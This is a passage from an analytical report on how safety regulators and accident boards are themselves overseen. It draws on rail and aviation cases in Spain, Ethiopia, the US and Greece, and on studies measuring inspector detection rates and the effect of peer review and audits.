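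The agency concluded in 2016 that the accident "has not been investigated in an independent manner", according to Railway PRO's *Spain*. Global Railway Review reports that employees of the track manager, the train operator and an engineering consultancy had taken part in the official investigation. The agency also objected that CIAF had focused on the derailment and given few details about other possible factors, and it suggested a new inquiry.

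CIAF (2016) replied that the minister had lawfully appointed its president and members from among respected professionals with railway experience. That defends those appointments but does not explain why companies with a stake in the findings should have helped to produce them.

The EU could not order a new investigation. According to a question by a member of the European Parliament, CIAF ruled one out in February 2024 because it saw no new evidence and no unexamined factor that could offer lessons (European Parliament's *Spain’s CIAF rules out an independent investigation into the Angrois accident* (2024)). The Australian case shows a weakness in requiring new evidence first, because the second team found most of its new evidence by reopening the case and looking for it. Still, a board has good reason not to repeat every disputed investigation.

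### Spain's reforms and a review by its peers

Spain has changed the law twice since the crash. Under a 2015 law, a parliamentary committee appoints CIAF's president on the minister's proposal, and the minister appoints the other members after informing the committee. In August 2024, a second law created a single independent authority for rail, sea and air accidents. According to an interview published after another serious train accident, near Adamuz in January 2026, the new authority was still not in place (Ara's *Train accident*). The interviewee also points out that one current member of CIAF had worked for 20 years at Renfe, the national train operator, and argues that members should never have worked for a Spanish railway company. As with the cable-car regulator, such a rule would exclude many of the available experts.

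EU law encourages rail accident boards to review one another's effectiveness and independence. In November 2024, reviewers from the Belgian, British and Czech boards spent two days at CIAF, the Spanish board. The NIB Network, to which Europe's rail accident boards belong, published their findings in *NIB Peer Review Report for NIB Spain* (2025). The reviewers thought CIAF appeared to work independently. Their main concern was that it may need a judge's approval to reach an accident site or see evidence, which in their view left it "at the mercy of the goodwill of the investigating judge".

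They feared that the 2024 law would not solve this and might make it worse. The law was meant to make investigations more independent of industry and ministers, but it could make them more dependent on the courts. The new authority would have to share its evidence with judges, apparently with no exception for witness statements, and courts could use those statements. A train driver who expects that will say less to investigators.

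The reviewers relied on CIAF's answers to a questionnaire and on what they learned during the visit. They did not discuss members' past careers at railway companies when commenting on independence. They also wrote that the industry had accepted all of CIAF's recommendations or was working on them. But in its figures for 2019 to 2023, CIAF classed 20% of recommendations from its investigations of serious accidents, and 37% of the rest, as not implemented, though some of these may still have been in progress. CIAF volunteered for the review and owns the report, which nobody may publish without its consent. A board with more to hide could decline to take part, or keep the report from the public.

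### When boards disagree about the same crash

Under international rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation. Other countries with a direct connection, such as the one where the aircraft was designed, can appoint an accredited representative to take part. They also receive a draft of the final report. If one of them comments within 60 days, the lead country must either revise the draft to include the substance of the comments or, if the commenting country wishes, append them to the report. France's accident board, the BEA, set out these rules in a press release (BEA 2023) because it thought Ethiopia had not followed them.

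Ethiopia led the investigation of Flight 302, the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Its investigators and the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that the plane's MCAS software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, but they disagreed about why the reading was false. According to AINonline's *NTSB Finds More Problems with Final Report on ET Max Crash* (2023), the Ethiopians blamed electrical faults that had existed since Boeing built the plane. The NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had hit the sensor and broken off its vane. It said it had given the Ethiopians evidence for this during the investigation, and they had left it out of their report.

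The boards also disagreed about whether the pilots could have recovered the plane. FlightGlobal reports that the Ethiopian investigators suggested this was impossible, while the NTSB argued that the crew could have recovered it by following the procedures in place at the time.

Each of these accounts suited someone in the country whose board proposed it, though this does not show that either board was biased. Boeing would be responsible for an electrical fault from the factory but not for a bird strike, and a plane that nobody could have saved reflects better on Ethiopian Airlines and its pilots. For preventing another crash, the dispute about the pilots mattered more than the dispute about the sensor. It affects how much a manufacturer can expect of a crew in an emergency, whereas the design allowed a single faulty sensor to activate MCAS whatever had damaged it.

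Ethiopia did not include the American comments in its final report. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them on its own website on December 27, 2022 (NTSB, 2022), and added further objections in January (NTSB, 2023). Readers can compare the arguments only if they know to look in both places. Under the international rules, nobody is responsible for deciding which board is right. If ICAO published every country's comments with the final report, a lead country could no longer leave them out, but the boards would still disagree.

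### Checks on the American board

The NTSB has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The staff investigate and draft a report, and the members vote on it. A member who disagrees can file a dissenting statement for publication with the report, but all the members rely on evidence gathered by the same staff. If investigators never interview a company's other pilots, as happened in the Norfolk Island case, a dissenting member may have no evidence that the interviews would have mattered.

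Anyone with a direct interest in an investigation can petition the NTSB to reconsider its findings. The petitioner must present new evidence or show that the findings are wrong, and the board itself decides. In 2014, it rejected a petition that attributed the 1996 loss of TWA Flight 800 to an explosion outside the aircraft. Petitioners have a right to an answer, which CASA and Pel-Air did not have when they commented on the ATSB's draft. But they have to prove an error largely from evidence that the board chose to collect.

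The US Government Accountability Office also reviews the National Transportation Safety Board. It looks at how the board manages its staff, money and training, and does not repeat its investigations. A similar audit of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau could have found that nobody followed up reviewers' comments, but it probably would not have found the weaknesses in the Civil Aviation Safety Authority's surveillance of the airline Pel-Air.

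None of these checks protects the members from the president. In May 2025, President Trump removed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, who challenged the decision in court. The law limits the grounds for removing members, as it does at the NRC, but the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on the Federal Trade Commission weakens Brown's case. The NTSB has a better argument for an exception to that ruling than the NRC, because it cannot write safety rules or fine anyone. But it decides appeals by pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended or revoked, and a court might regard that as an executive power.

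The effect of the removal on the board's work is harder to judge. In January 2026, the NTSB blamed failures at the FAA for the collision between an airliner and an army helicopter over Washington a year earlier, so the remaining members were still willing to criticise a government agency. But a member who fears dismissal could soften a finding before the vote, and the public would see only the final wording. If the NTSB published the staff's draft findings alongside the adopted version, outsiders could check whether members tend to remove criticism of the government.

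## Railway safety authorities supervised from above in the United States and Europe

The United States and the European Union have each placed a permanent body above state or national rail safety authorities. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA), the part of the US Department of Transportation that helps pay for public transport, certifies the state agencies that oversee subways and trams, and can withhold money from a state whose agency falls short. The EU Agency for Railways audits the rail safety authority of each member country. It has no money to withhold, so it reports its findings to the country concerned and to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

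### What a certificate requires

American states oversee the safety of their own subways and trams. Until 2012, the Federal Transit Administration (FTA) had little power over how well they did this. A law passed that year let it set standards for the states' agencies and certify those that met them. Williams, who headed the FTA in 2019, told Congress in testimony that there were 31 such agencies.

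An agency must be legally and financially independent of the railways it oversees. According to Railway Age's *FTA, states strengthen SSO Programs; WMATA oversight transferred*, it also needs enough trained staff for the number, size and complexity of those railways. The FTA audits each agency every three years.

States had until April 15, 2019 to get their safety oversight agencies certified. Metro Magazine's *Washington D.C. meets state safety oversight program deadline* reported that the FTA could neither waive nor extend the deadline, and that transit agencies in any state that missed it could not receive new federal money.

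An example shows why such a rule is effective. Suppose a competent agency costs a state $5 million a year, and the FTA may withhold $15 million in grants if the state has none. A state that cares only about money will pay for the agency if it thinks the chance of losing the grants is above one in three. The 2019 rule put far more money at risk and required the FTA to impose the penalty, and every state with urban rail met the deadline.

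A certificate shows only that an agency has the required powers, staff and independence. The FTA cannot tell in advance whether the agency will use those powers.

### Washington's committee without powers

Washington's subway, Metrorail, serves the District of Columbia, Maryland and Virginia. Until 2015, officials from the three jurisdictions oversaw its safety through a joint committee. The committee could not fine the operator, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), or order it to make repairs. In 2009, WMATA for a time refused to let the committee's monitors walk the tracks while trains were running.

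On January 12, 2015, power cables short-circuited near L'Enfant Plaza station in Washington and filled a Metro tunnel with smoke. A train stopped in the tunnel, and its passengers waited more than half an hour for rescue. One passenger died, and 91 people were injured. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed poor inspection and maintenance by the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA), which runs the Metro. It found that these problems had persisted partly because the Tri-State Oversight Committee and the Federal Transit Administration had supervised WMATA inadequately.

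The NTSB wanted the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates mainline railways and can fine them, to take over from the committee. The transportation secretary instead gave the job to the FTA, which could not impose fines, in October 2015. Trains' *FTA releases Washington Metro to local control* lists a derailment and frequent delays among the other problems that led to the takeover.

The FTA was now inspecting the railway itself. According to its *FTA WMATA Oversight Timeline*, the agency published three investigations in 2016, on trains that passed stop signals, the securing of parked trains, and the power supply. It followed each with an order to WMATA. According to Mass Transit's *FTA transfers safety oversight of WMATA to WMSC*, the FTA had verified 188 safety improvements by 2019.

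But direct federal oversight did not quickly remove the danger that had caused the fatal accident. In March 2016, five months after the takeover, cables caught fire in another tunnel. WMATA closed the whole system for a day to inspect its cables and found damage in 26 places.

The takeover was meant to be temporary, but ending it required three legislatures to pass identical laws creating a new oversight body. In February 2016, the FTA gave them a year to do so. When they missed the deadline, it withheld 5% of that year's formula grants from transit systems in all three jurisdictions, according to the Federal Transit Administration's *FTA to Withhold Transit Funding from DC, Maryland and Virginia*. The jurisdictions set up the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission later in 2017. The Federal Transit Administration's *FTA Ready to Transfer WMATA Metrorail Safety Oversight to Washington Metrorail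 Safety* (2019) announced the commission's certification on March 18, 2019, four weeks before the national deadline, and the release of about $48.5 million.

The timing suggests that the financial pressure helped, although the 2015 death and the 2016 shutdown also gave politicians reasons to act. But the penalty hurt people who had no control over the delay. For example, a Maryland bus company could lose money because Virginia legislators had not passed a subway law.

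The FTA also used its control over funding to influence how WMATA ran its trains. In 2016, WMATA cut its late-night service to make time for repairs. In February 2019, the FTA threatened to withhold up to $1.6 billion from the region if WMATA restored the service, according to Metro Magazine's *FTA threatens to withhold funds if WMATA restores late-night services* (2019). More time for repairs is a reasonable aim, but an agency that controls so much funding can also overrule local choices that have little to do with safety.

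The new commission has proved much stronger than the old committee. After a derailment in October 2021, the commission ordered WMATA to withdraw all its newest cars, about 60% of the fleet, because their wheels could shift on the axles. The committee could not have given such an order. Passengers faced long waits for months.

### Boston's regulator and its unused powers

The Massachusetts Department of Public Utilities, which oversees the subway and tram lines of the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA) in Boston, already had strong legal powers. It can issue orders to the MBTA or take it to court. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) certified the department in 2018. In October 2019, FTA auditors found 16 ways in which the department did not comply with federal requirements, and seven of these were still unresolved in April 2022.

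By then the MBTA's safety record had become alarming. The Federal Transit Administration's *Safety Management Inspection* (2022) reports 13 collisions between trains carrying passengers on American light rail, which includes trams, from 2017 to 2021. These collisions injured 48 people. The MBTA accounted for five of the collisions and 45 of the injuries. On April 10, 2022, the door of an MBTA subway car trapped a passenger, who died. Four days later, the FTA announced that it would inspect both the MBTA and the department.

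FTA staff reviewed more than 1,500 documents, held over 200 interviews and inspected tracks, depots and the control centre. They found that the MBTA had taken on too much work. Its construction budget had more than doubled in four years, to over $2 billion, but it relied on existing maintenance and operating staff to support the projects. Its rules allowed a chief inspector to work 20 hours in a day and start the next shift four hours later. Many employees regarded accidents as freak events and considered staff shortages and long overtime normal. This closely resembles the drift that Vaughan described at NASA.

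The department had not stopped this. FTA inspectors found that it rarely used its power to compel the MBTA to act. The two bodies took almost two years on average to complete a plan for correcting a safety problem. The department had a director and six field staff, many of them new. The number of correction plans it oversaw after accidents rose from four in 2019 to 42 in 2021, but it did not use its enforcement powers to get the work finished on time.

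The inspection also raised the question of whether the department was still independent of the MBTA. The FTA had twice checked that it was, the first time by reading the relevant laws and organisation charts. The MBTA then got a new board. The governor of Massachusetts appointed most of its members and also approved the appointment of the three commissioners who ran the department. Both bodies therefore depended on the same politician, who might not welcome a costly order from the department to the MBTA. The FTA did not claim that the governor had interfered.

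In June 2022, before issuing its final report, the FTA ordered the MBTA to repair its tracks, secure disabled trains properly, reduce fatigue in the control centre, and stop staff with lapsed certificates from working. It also ordered the department to make sure the MBTA did so. The final report in August added 20 findings about the MBTA and four about the department.

| Body | Main orders in August 2022 |
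|---|---|
| MBTA (operator) | Work out how many staff it needs over five years, and which work it can do safely until it has them |
| | Set explicit criteria for ranking safety risks and deciding which to accept |
| | Repair radio dead spots and supervise train operations more closely |
| Department of Public Utilities (regulator) | Recalculate how many staff it needs, then hire and train them |
| | Decide when it will use its enforcement powers |
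| | Commission or carry out a legal assessment of its independence from the MBTA |
| | Assess whether other MBTA staff work too many hours |
| | Approve the MBTA's correction plans and see that it carries them out |

The Federal Transit Administration (FTA)'s *Special Directive No. 22-13* (2022) sets out the penalties the department could face for disobeying it. The FTA could withhold the department's own grant and up to 5% of the state's main urban transit grants. It could also make the MBTA spend all its federal transit money on safety until the department qualified for a certificate again. The department could petition for reconsideration, but the petition would go to the head of the FTA, the agency that had issued the order.

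In Massachusetts, unlike in Washington, the FTA left the local regulator in place and supervised it closely, at first in weekly meetings. According to the FTA's *Closure of Corrective Action Plans Related to Workforce Assessment and Hiring* (2023), the department had carried out the FTA's staffing orders within a year. Massachusetts's *2023 Triennial Audit* reports that the MBTA got federal approval for its plans under all eight directives, though approval does not show that the plans were carried out. In 2024, the FTA audited the department again and found no breaches, compared with 16 five years earlier. It cautioned that this audit was separate from the 2022 inspection and did not measure progress on the orders.

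### What auditors found at the FTA

The FTA's criticism of the slow progress in Boston applies partly to the FTA itself. It had known about the department's weaknesses since 2019 but did not issue its first special directive to the department until June 2022, after the passenger's death.

Federal auditors had already found problems that might help explain the delay. In 2016, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FTA had no final procedures for deciding when to take over a state's oversight or how to hand it back. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office found that the FTA had no method for judging whether state agencies were using their enforcement powers effectively. Such a method should detect the weakness of Boston's regulator, which had enforcement powers but seldom used them. The GAO also thought the FTA gave state agencies too little guidance on directing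 inspections to the greatest risks.

These auditors can recommend better procedures to the FTA, but they cannot withhold money from it. The chain of oversight above the FTA therefore ends with the transportation secretary and Congress.

### How the EU agency audits national authorities

The railway safety directive (European Union, 2020) requires every member state with a railway to have a safety authority, which licenses and inspects railway companies, and a separate accident board. The European Union Agency for Railways monitors the safety authorities, partly for commercial reasons. According to its *Policy NSA Monitoring* (2021), differences between authorities make it harder for small companies to enter another country's market, so its audits are supposed to make authorities work more similarly and trust one another more.

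The European Union Agency for Railways planned to audit each national safety authority once between 2022 and 2024. Each authority could choose between two types of audit. A compliance audit checks whether the authority meets its legal duties and carries them out effectively. A maturity-model audit assesses how well developed an organisation's methods are. The agency's *NSA Monitoring* (2022) applies the model to the authority's internal processes and the connections between them. For the cable-car regulator, a compliance auditor might ask whether it has an inspection plan and follows it. An auditor using the maturity model might also ask whether last year's findings changed this year's plan.

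Letting an authority choose how it is audited may encourage it to cooperate, but one that has clearly broken the law might prefer the maturity model. Auditors from other national authorities can join the team, which adds some peer review.

The agency expected the audits to need about five full-time staff a year. If it audits 25 EU countries, Norway, Switzerland and the Channel Tunnel's safety body in three years, each authority gets on average

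5 × 3 ÷ 28 ≈ 0.54 person-years,

or a little over six months of one person's work. That is enough to examine an authority's procedures and some of its files, but not to repeat many of its inspections.

The auditors send their report to the authority, its government and the Commission, and normally keep it confidential. Under the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2016/796* (2016), if a deficiency stops an authority from doing its job effectively, the agency recommends corrective steps and agrees a time limit with it. If the authority disagrees or does nothing, the agency informs the Commission. The Commission asks for an explanation and can take further action if the answer is inadequate. Its strongest step is to take the country to the EU's Court of Justice. Unlike the FTA in Washington, neither the agency nor the Commission can send its own inspectors to replace a safety authority.

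The European Union Agency for Railways' *Decision n° 363 of the Management Board* (2024) sets out a new policy that has applied since 2025. The policy keeps both types of audit and has no fixed end date, whereas the previous one covered a single three-year cycle.

In November 2025, the European Commission published an evaluation of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). The agency's own summary, *European Commission Evaluation Report Highlights ERA's Strong Performance* (2025), stresses that the Commission found the agency fit for purpose, but also acknowledges that its resources are strained. Railway PRO's *EU review calls for stronger, better-resourced ERA* explains that the agency had taken on authorising trains and certifying operators across the EU without a matching increase in staff and money. The Commission said it would propose a revised law by 2026.

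### What was known before the Tempi collision

On the night of February 28, 2023, a passenger train and a freight train travelling in opposite directions on the same track collided near Tempi, Greece, killing 57 people, most of them students. The passenger train had left Larissa, in central Greece, at 23:05 with 352 people on board. According to *Rail Accident Summary* (2025), the official account by Greece's new accident board, EODASAAM, the trains were moving for about 13 minutes before they collided shortly after 23:18.

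The station master had set the route by hand and forgotten to return a pair of switches to their normal position. *Learning from the Tempi accident* (Accou, 2025), a presentation for the EU agency, explains why nobody noticed. The station master was inexperienced, his control panel was confusing, and he was handling an exceptional number of calls. The train's drivers may not have found the route strange, because trains often used the opposite track. OSE, the company that ran the tracks, did no preventive maintenance on its main signalling equipment and did not lower speeds where the signals were out of order.

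Greece's safety authority, the Regulatory Authority for Railways (RAS), had described much of this danger in public. Its *Annual Safety Report 2019* (2020) warned that large parts of the main lines were working without signals or remote control because of theft and a lack of money. An automatic system that could have stopped trains was installed on many sections but did not work. The report went to the transport ministry and the EU agency. RAS also listed Greece's accident board as a recipient, noting that the board was "not active for the time being".

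RAS also acknowledged its own limits. Its safety unit had four employees. It had planned 26 checks for 2019, reduced the plan to 20 for lack of resources, and carried out 11. It checked OSE only twice, once on maintenance work and once on a course for trainee drivers. Yet in the same report RAS found a clear trend towards improvement, since serious accidents had fallen from 24 in 2018 to 18 in 2019. As with the American nuclear industry's safety record, a fall in ordinary accidents was weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster.

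The EU agency knew about RAS's difficulties too. Its auditors spent four days in Athens in June 2019 examining whether RAS had adequate staff and how it supervised railway companies. That November, the two bodies agreed on a plan to correct the problems, and in 2020 RAS reported that it was following the plan faithfully. The agency's director, Josef Doppelbauer, later pointed to earlier warnings. According to The Greek Herald's *Safety warnings issued since 2014 about Greece's railways, European agency says*, the agency had been warning about Greek railways since at least 2014, and its published statistics regularly placed Greece among the countries with high death rates.

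The lack of an accident board made it harder to learn from smaller accidents. Greece founded the board only in January 2023, though its railway head, Christos Papadimitriou, said it should have existed since 2004. It had no leadership or investigators when the trains collided a month later (The Press Project's *Long-awaited report on Tempe case*). Until then, the railway companies investigated their own accidents. Accou notes that they focused on mistakes by individual staff, and that RAS reinforced this by focusing on breaches of the rules.

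### Who could have acted

OSE could have reduced the danger by lowering speeds wherever the signals had failed. The government could have given RAS more inspectors, set up the accident board and made sure that new signals were installed. To Vima's *EODASAAM chief government neglect and austerity to blame for Tempi train tragedy* reports that a €41 million contract to restore signalling and remote control was supposed to take two years but was still unfinished after eight extensions. Papadimitriou believes that the accident would not have happened if the work had been completed.

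RAS had strong powers in law. Under EU law, a safety authority must restrict or revoke a track company's authorisation if the company no longer meets its conditions. Revoking OSE's authorisation would have stopped most of the country's trains, which a small authority would hesitate to do. But RAS could have restricted the authorisation instead, requiring only lower speeds on lines without working signals.

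RAS also missed a problem that it could have found before the crash by asking for station masters' training records. Three days after the crash, it began investigating OSE. Within weeks, it reported that it had found no proof that recently hired station masters had completed their basic training, and called this an "immediate and serious" threat to safety (Deccan Herald's *Serious safety faults in Greek rail network*). Accou also finds that RAS had overlooked critical weaknesses in OSE's safety management when it authorised the company, and that the regulator's later findings led to no noticeable change.

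Greece had no accident board for almost 19 years, although the European Commission could have taken it to court over the missing board. Two weeks before the crash, the Commission decided to take Greece to court over a related failing. Greece had not signed the contract with OSE that EU law requires to set the company's funding and performance targets. The decision came too late for a judgment to prevent the collision.

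The Greek case differs from Davis-Besse and the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulators relied on companies that had not told them about the main danger. At Tempi, RAS, the ministry and the EU agency all knew that the signals did not work and that RAS was short of inspectors. In Strulovici's model of a chain of monitors, a successful accusation automatically leads to a fine, but in Greece each body passed its findings to another and nobody was penalized for ignoring them.

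### What the investigation found and what a trial can settle

Greece's accident board, EODASAAM, published its report on a deadly train crash in February 2025, two years after the crash. Reuters' *Greek inquiry finds gaps in rail safety, two years after deadly crash* (2025) described it as the first investigation by a national authority to reach a conclusion. The board blamed chronic safety gaps and warned that Greece still had to close them.

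The lack of a working board in 2023 also damaged the investigation. Investigators told reporters that evidence at the site had been destroyed within three days, according to ANSA. The board raised the possibility that unreported fuel was present, but the loss of evidence makes this harder to confirm or rule out.

According to To Vima's *Greek transport safety body issues recommendations in Tempi crash report*, Greece's transport safety board made 17 recommendations after the Tempi crash. The board cannot enforce them, but it expects progress reports every six months. Railway Gazette reports that the board considered it especially urgent for RAS to strengthen its supervision of safety. The board also wants RAS to require companies to report safety incidents. Proto Thema's *EODASAM conclusion the causes that led to the tragic accident of Tempi* (2025) lists proposals that include clarifying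 how RAS and the transport ministry divide responsibility for safety, so that neither can assume the other is dealing with a problem.

The board also made a recommendation to the EU agency. Accou's presentation includes the agency and the Commission among the bodies whose work fell short, because the issues the agency had identified did not lead to improvements quickly enough. More money for the agency might not have changed this, since its auditors had visited RAS more than three years before the crash and a larger team would have faced the same difficulty in getting Greece to act.

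The main criminal trial, with 36 defendants, was due to open in Larissa in March 2026. Judges have to decide whether particular people committed crimes, so even convictions would not explain why years of warnings had so little effect. Under Greece's constitution, only parliament can decide to prosecute ministers for what they did in office, so other politicians decide whether the ministers who set the budgets of OSE and RAS are prosecuted.

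### Takeover, money, reports and courts

| Sanction | Who can use it | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | FTA | Washington, 2015–2019 | The higher body needs inspectors of its own and stops being a second check |
| Withheld or redirected money | FTA | Washington, 2017–2019 | Withholding it can hurt passengers and other transit agencies |
| Report and recommendations | EU agency | Greece, 2019 | It depends on someone else to act |
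| Court proceedings | European Commission | Greece, 2023 | They can take years |

A takeover works fastest, but while the FTA oversaw Metrorail directly, nobody supervised the FTA the way it normally supervises a state agency. A takeover also requires enough competent inspectors. The FTA could manage one city for three and a half years, but would have struggled with ten. The EU agency, with about five people for all its audits, could not run even one national authority.

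Financial penalties have worked best of the four at getting governments to create or strengthen an authority, but they did much less to make an existing authority use its powers. Massachusetts kept its certificate and its funding between 2019 and 2022 while its regulator left federal findings unresolved. To change that, the FTA had to inspect the railway itself and set specific tasks for the regulator.

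Reports cost little and can cover every authority, but the EU weakens its reports by keeping them confidential. Greek passengers and journalists could learn from RAS's annual report that the 2019 audit had taken place, but not what the auditors had found. The FTA published its findings on Boston in full, so local politicians and newspapers could ask every month what had been done about them. The EU could publish its audits too, although authorities might then be less open with the auditors.

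The EU could also copy the American approach and make its railway grants conditional on a working safety authority and accident board. However, withholding grants could delay the repairs that a neglected railway needs most. EU money was helping to pay for the unfinished Greek signalling contract, for instance. The FTA's threat to make the MBTA spend all its federal money on safety avoids this problem, because the railway would still receive the money.

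## How often inspectors miss or disagree, and whether checking them helps

People write case histories about inspections that failed, so even a large collection of them cannot show how common failure is. Researchers have measured the frequency of failure more directly among nuclear, food and pollution inspectors. They have also run experiments to test whether checking inspectors changes what they report.

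### Estimating what nobody recorded

An inspector can report only the violations she finds, so a clean report may mean that the plant is sound or that she missed something. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to separate these explanations. The basic idea is that a violation enters the records only if two things happen:

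chance of a recorded violation = chance of a violation × chance that the inspector detects it.

An inspector's record at one plant is not enough to work out how often the plant breaks a rule or what share of violations she detects. If the plant breaks the rule half the time and she detects 40% of violations, she will record one on 20% of her visits. She will record just as many if the plant breaks the rule a quarter of the time and she detects 80%.

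Records from many inspectors and plants can show how often inspectors miss violations. If two inspectors visit similar plants and one records violations three times as often, she probably detects about three times as many. This gives only the ratio between their detection rates, but records from the worst plants help estimate the actual rates. Where a violation is almost certain, an inspector who detects everything will record one on nearly every visit. If an inspector records violations on only 50% of her visits even to these plants, she is probably missing half. Feinstein's models estimated violation and detection rates together, and allowed for violations that persist from one inspection to the next.

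*Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, cites a study of forty nuclear inspectors, apparently Feinstein's, in which detection rates ranged from under 10% to over 60%. If a violation persists through three inspections, an inspector who detects 10% of violations has a 73% chance (0.9³) of missing it every time, while one who detects 60% has about a 6% chance (0.4³).

These estimates depend on the equations a researcher chooses. *Gains, Claims and Pains* (Cohen, 2007), a thesis on workplace safety, lists cases where the method cannot separate violations from detection. One is when the chance of a violation and the chance of detecting it both follow exponential functions. Doubling every violation rate and halving every detection rate then leaves the expected records unchanged, so more data would not help. Feinstein's data also predate the NRC's present inspection system.

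Another difficulty is that managers do not assign inspectors to plants at random. Amore, Le Coq and Schwenen (2025), in *Regulation, Compliance, and Proximity*, found that the NRC disproportionately sends less experienced inspectors to plants far from its regional offices. An earlier version of the paper reported more safety incidents at those distant plants. A simple comparison could therefore blame inspectors for problems that come from the plants. They estimate that doubling an inspector's experience raised plant employees' scores in emergency training by only 0.3 percentage points. They equate this with about $1.2 billion a year in avoided revenue losses for the industry, but that figure depends heavily on how they convert scores into money.

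A cruder way to look for missed problems is to compare the findings of two sets of inspectors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, an anti-nuclear group in 1993 compared the NRC's public reports with confidential ones from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. The NRC's reports noted fewer than half of the shortcomings the institute had identified. But NRC inspectors had access to the institute's findings, so they may have known about some of the others and left them out.

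### The same rules and different findings

In 2013, GAO compared the findings that the NRC's four regional offices recorded from 2000 to 2012, separating those of very low risk from more serious ones.

| Region | Reactors | Low-risk findings per reactor | Low-risk findings per 1,000 inspection hours | Serious findings per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 26 | 96.8 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Southeast | 33 | 57.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
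| Midwest | 24 | 131.2 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| West | 21 | 153.6 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

Inspectors in the West recorded 2.7 times as many low-risk findings per reactor as those in the Southeast, and 2.3 times as many per hour of inspection. GAO also gives a ratio of more than 3.5, which it gets by dividing the hourly rate by the number of reactors. Total hours already reflect how many reactors a region has, so 2.3 is a better guide.

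NRC officials suggested several innocent explanations for the gap, and GAO tested those it could. Longer inspections did not explain it, as the hourly rates show. Age did not explain it either, since reactors in the Southeast were older on average. Ownership might explain some of it. Officials said that a fleet, a group of plants under the same owner or manager, often corrects a problem at all its plants after inspectors find it at one. Fleets included 94% of reactors in the Southeast, compared with 24% in the West. GAO had no data to test whether plants in the West were worse maintained.

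Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, thought the western region looked for minor problems more aggressively. Managers also differed over what counted as "more than minor", and could record several related problems as one finding or as many. The two regions had nearly the same number of serious findings per reactor, which supports this account, because one would expect many more in the West if its plants were 2.7 times worse. Headquarters helps review serious findings, which officials said makes them more consistent.

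After the audit, the NRC gave staff from headquarters and all four regions the same cases to assess. According to GAO, the agency's December 2014 analysis confirmed that the regions applied some guidance differently. The analysis did not establish which region was right.

Comparisons between regions are uncertain because the plants may differ. Ho and the public health department in Seattle and King County avoided this problem by sending two food inspectors to the same premises together and having them score separately. The inspectors disagreed 60% of the time, according to the department's own account, *Two heads are better than one* (Public Health Insider, 2016).

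How alarming this is depends on what counts as disagreement. Suppose two inspectors each fill in a 50-item form, and they count as disagreeing if they differ on any item. If they agree on each item 98.2% of the time, the chance that their forms match completely is only 0.982⁵⁰, or about 40%. A 60% disagreement rate could therefore occur even when inspectors agree on nearly every item. But a single item, such as the temperature of cooked chicken, can matter more than the other 49.

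Inspectors disagreed about how large a risk was and how the health code applied to it. The federal model food code runs to nearly 800 pages, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. One inspector said that comparing assessments with colleagues had been a "wake-up call".

### What happens when someone checks

The paired visits were part of a larger experiment. Starting in 2014, the researchers randomly assigned half of the county's food inspectors to peer review by colleagues in the same department. For 16 weeks, each of these inspectors spent one day a week inspecting with a randomly chosen colleague. They also had weekly group meetings. The other half worked as usual.

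Ho measured the effect by comparing more than 28,000 inspections that members of the two groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17% to 19% more violations. According to Stanford Lawyer, the increase came from inspectors who had previously been reluctant to cite violations, so the differences between inspectors also appeared to shrink.

Random assignment makes it likely that the programme caused these changes, but the changes do not prove that inspections became more accurate. A lenient inspector may have learned to recognise a real hazard, or may have started citing trivial faults to avoid looking careless. Tests with known answers could have shown which happened. King County has since made peer review standard practice, so there is no longer an untreated group for checking whether the effect lasts.

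Ho and Ouellette's *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government* describes a later, less encouraging experiment in which scientists commented on randomly selected patent applications. The comments led examiners to search the scientific literature more, but the results were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier writers had expected. The experiment does not contradict the King County result, because these reviewers were outside experts commenting on individual cases. It does show that the benefits of peer review depend on how an agency organises it.

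Neither experiment dealt with inspectors who had a reason to lie. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories must have private auditors measure their pollution. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who could lose a client by reporting a violation. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative at 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with these features:

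- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to pay for proper measurements.
- Independent technicians back-checked a random sample of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate, a simpler version of the incentive in Rahman's contract.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest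 report.

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants got the first three together. Perhaps auditors became more honest because factories could no longer dismiss them, because they feared back-checks, or because they could afford to take measurements. The accuracy bonus came later, but its effect cannot be isolated either, because auditors by then had a year's experience of the new system. Testing every combination of the four changes would have required 16 groups of about 30 plants each. A regulator that introduces only back-checks should therefore not expect false reports to fall by 80%.

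*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, describes an experiment that more than doubled inspections by Gujarat's regulator at randomly chosen plants. Inspectors cited more violations, but they did not find additional extreme polluters or impose additional costly penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly. Inspectors targeted the worst polluters better when they chose plants themselves than when a schedule sent them everywhere. This gives some support to the NRC's argument that the number of inspection hours matters less than how inspectors use them. But good targeting depends on inspectors knowing where to look, which they did not at Davis-Besse.

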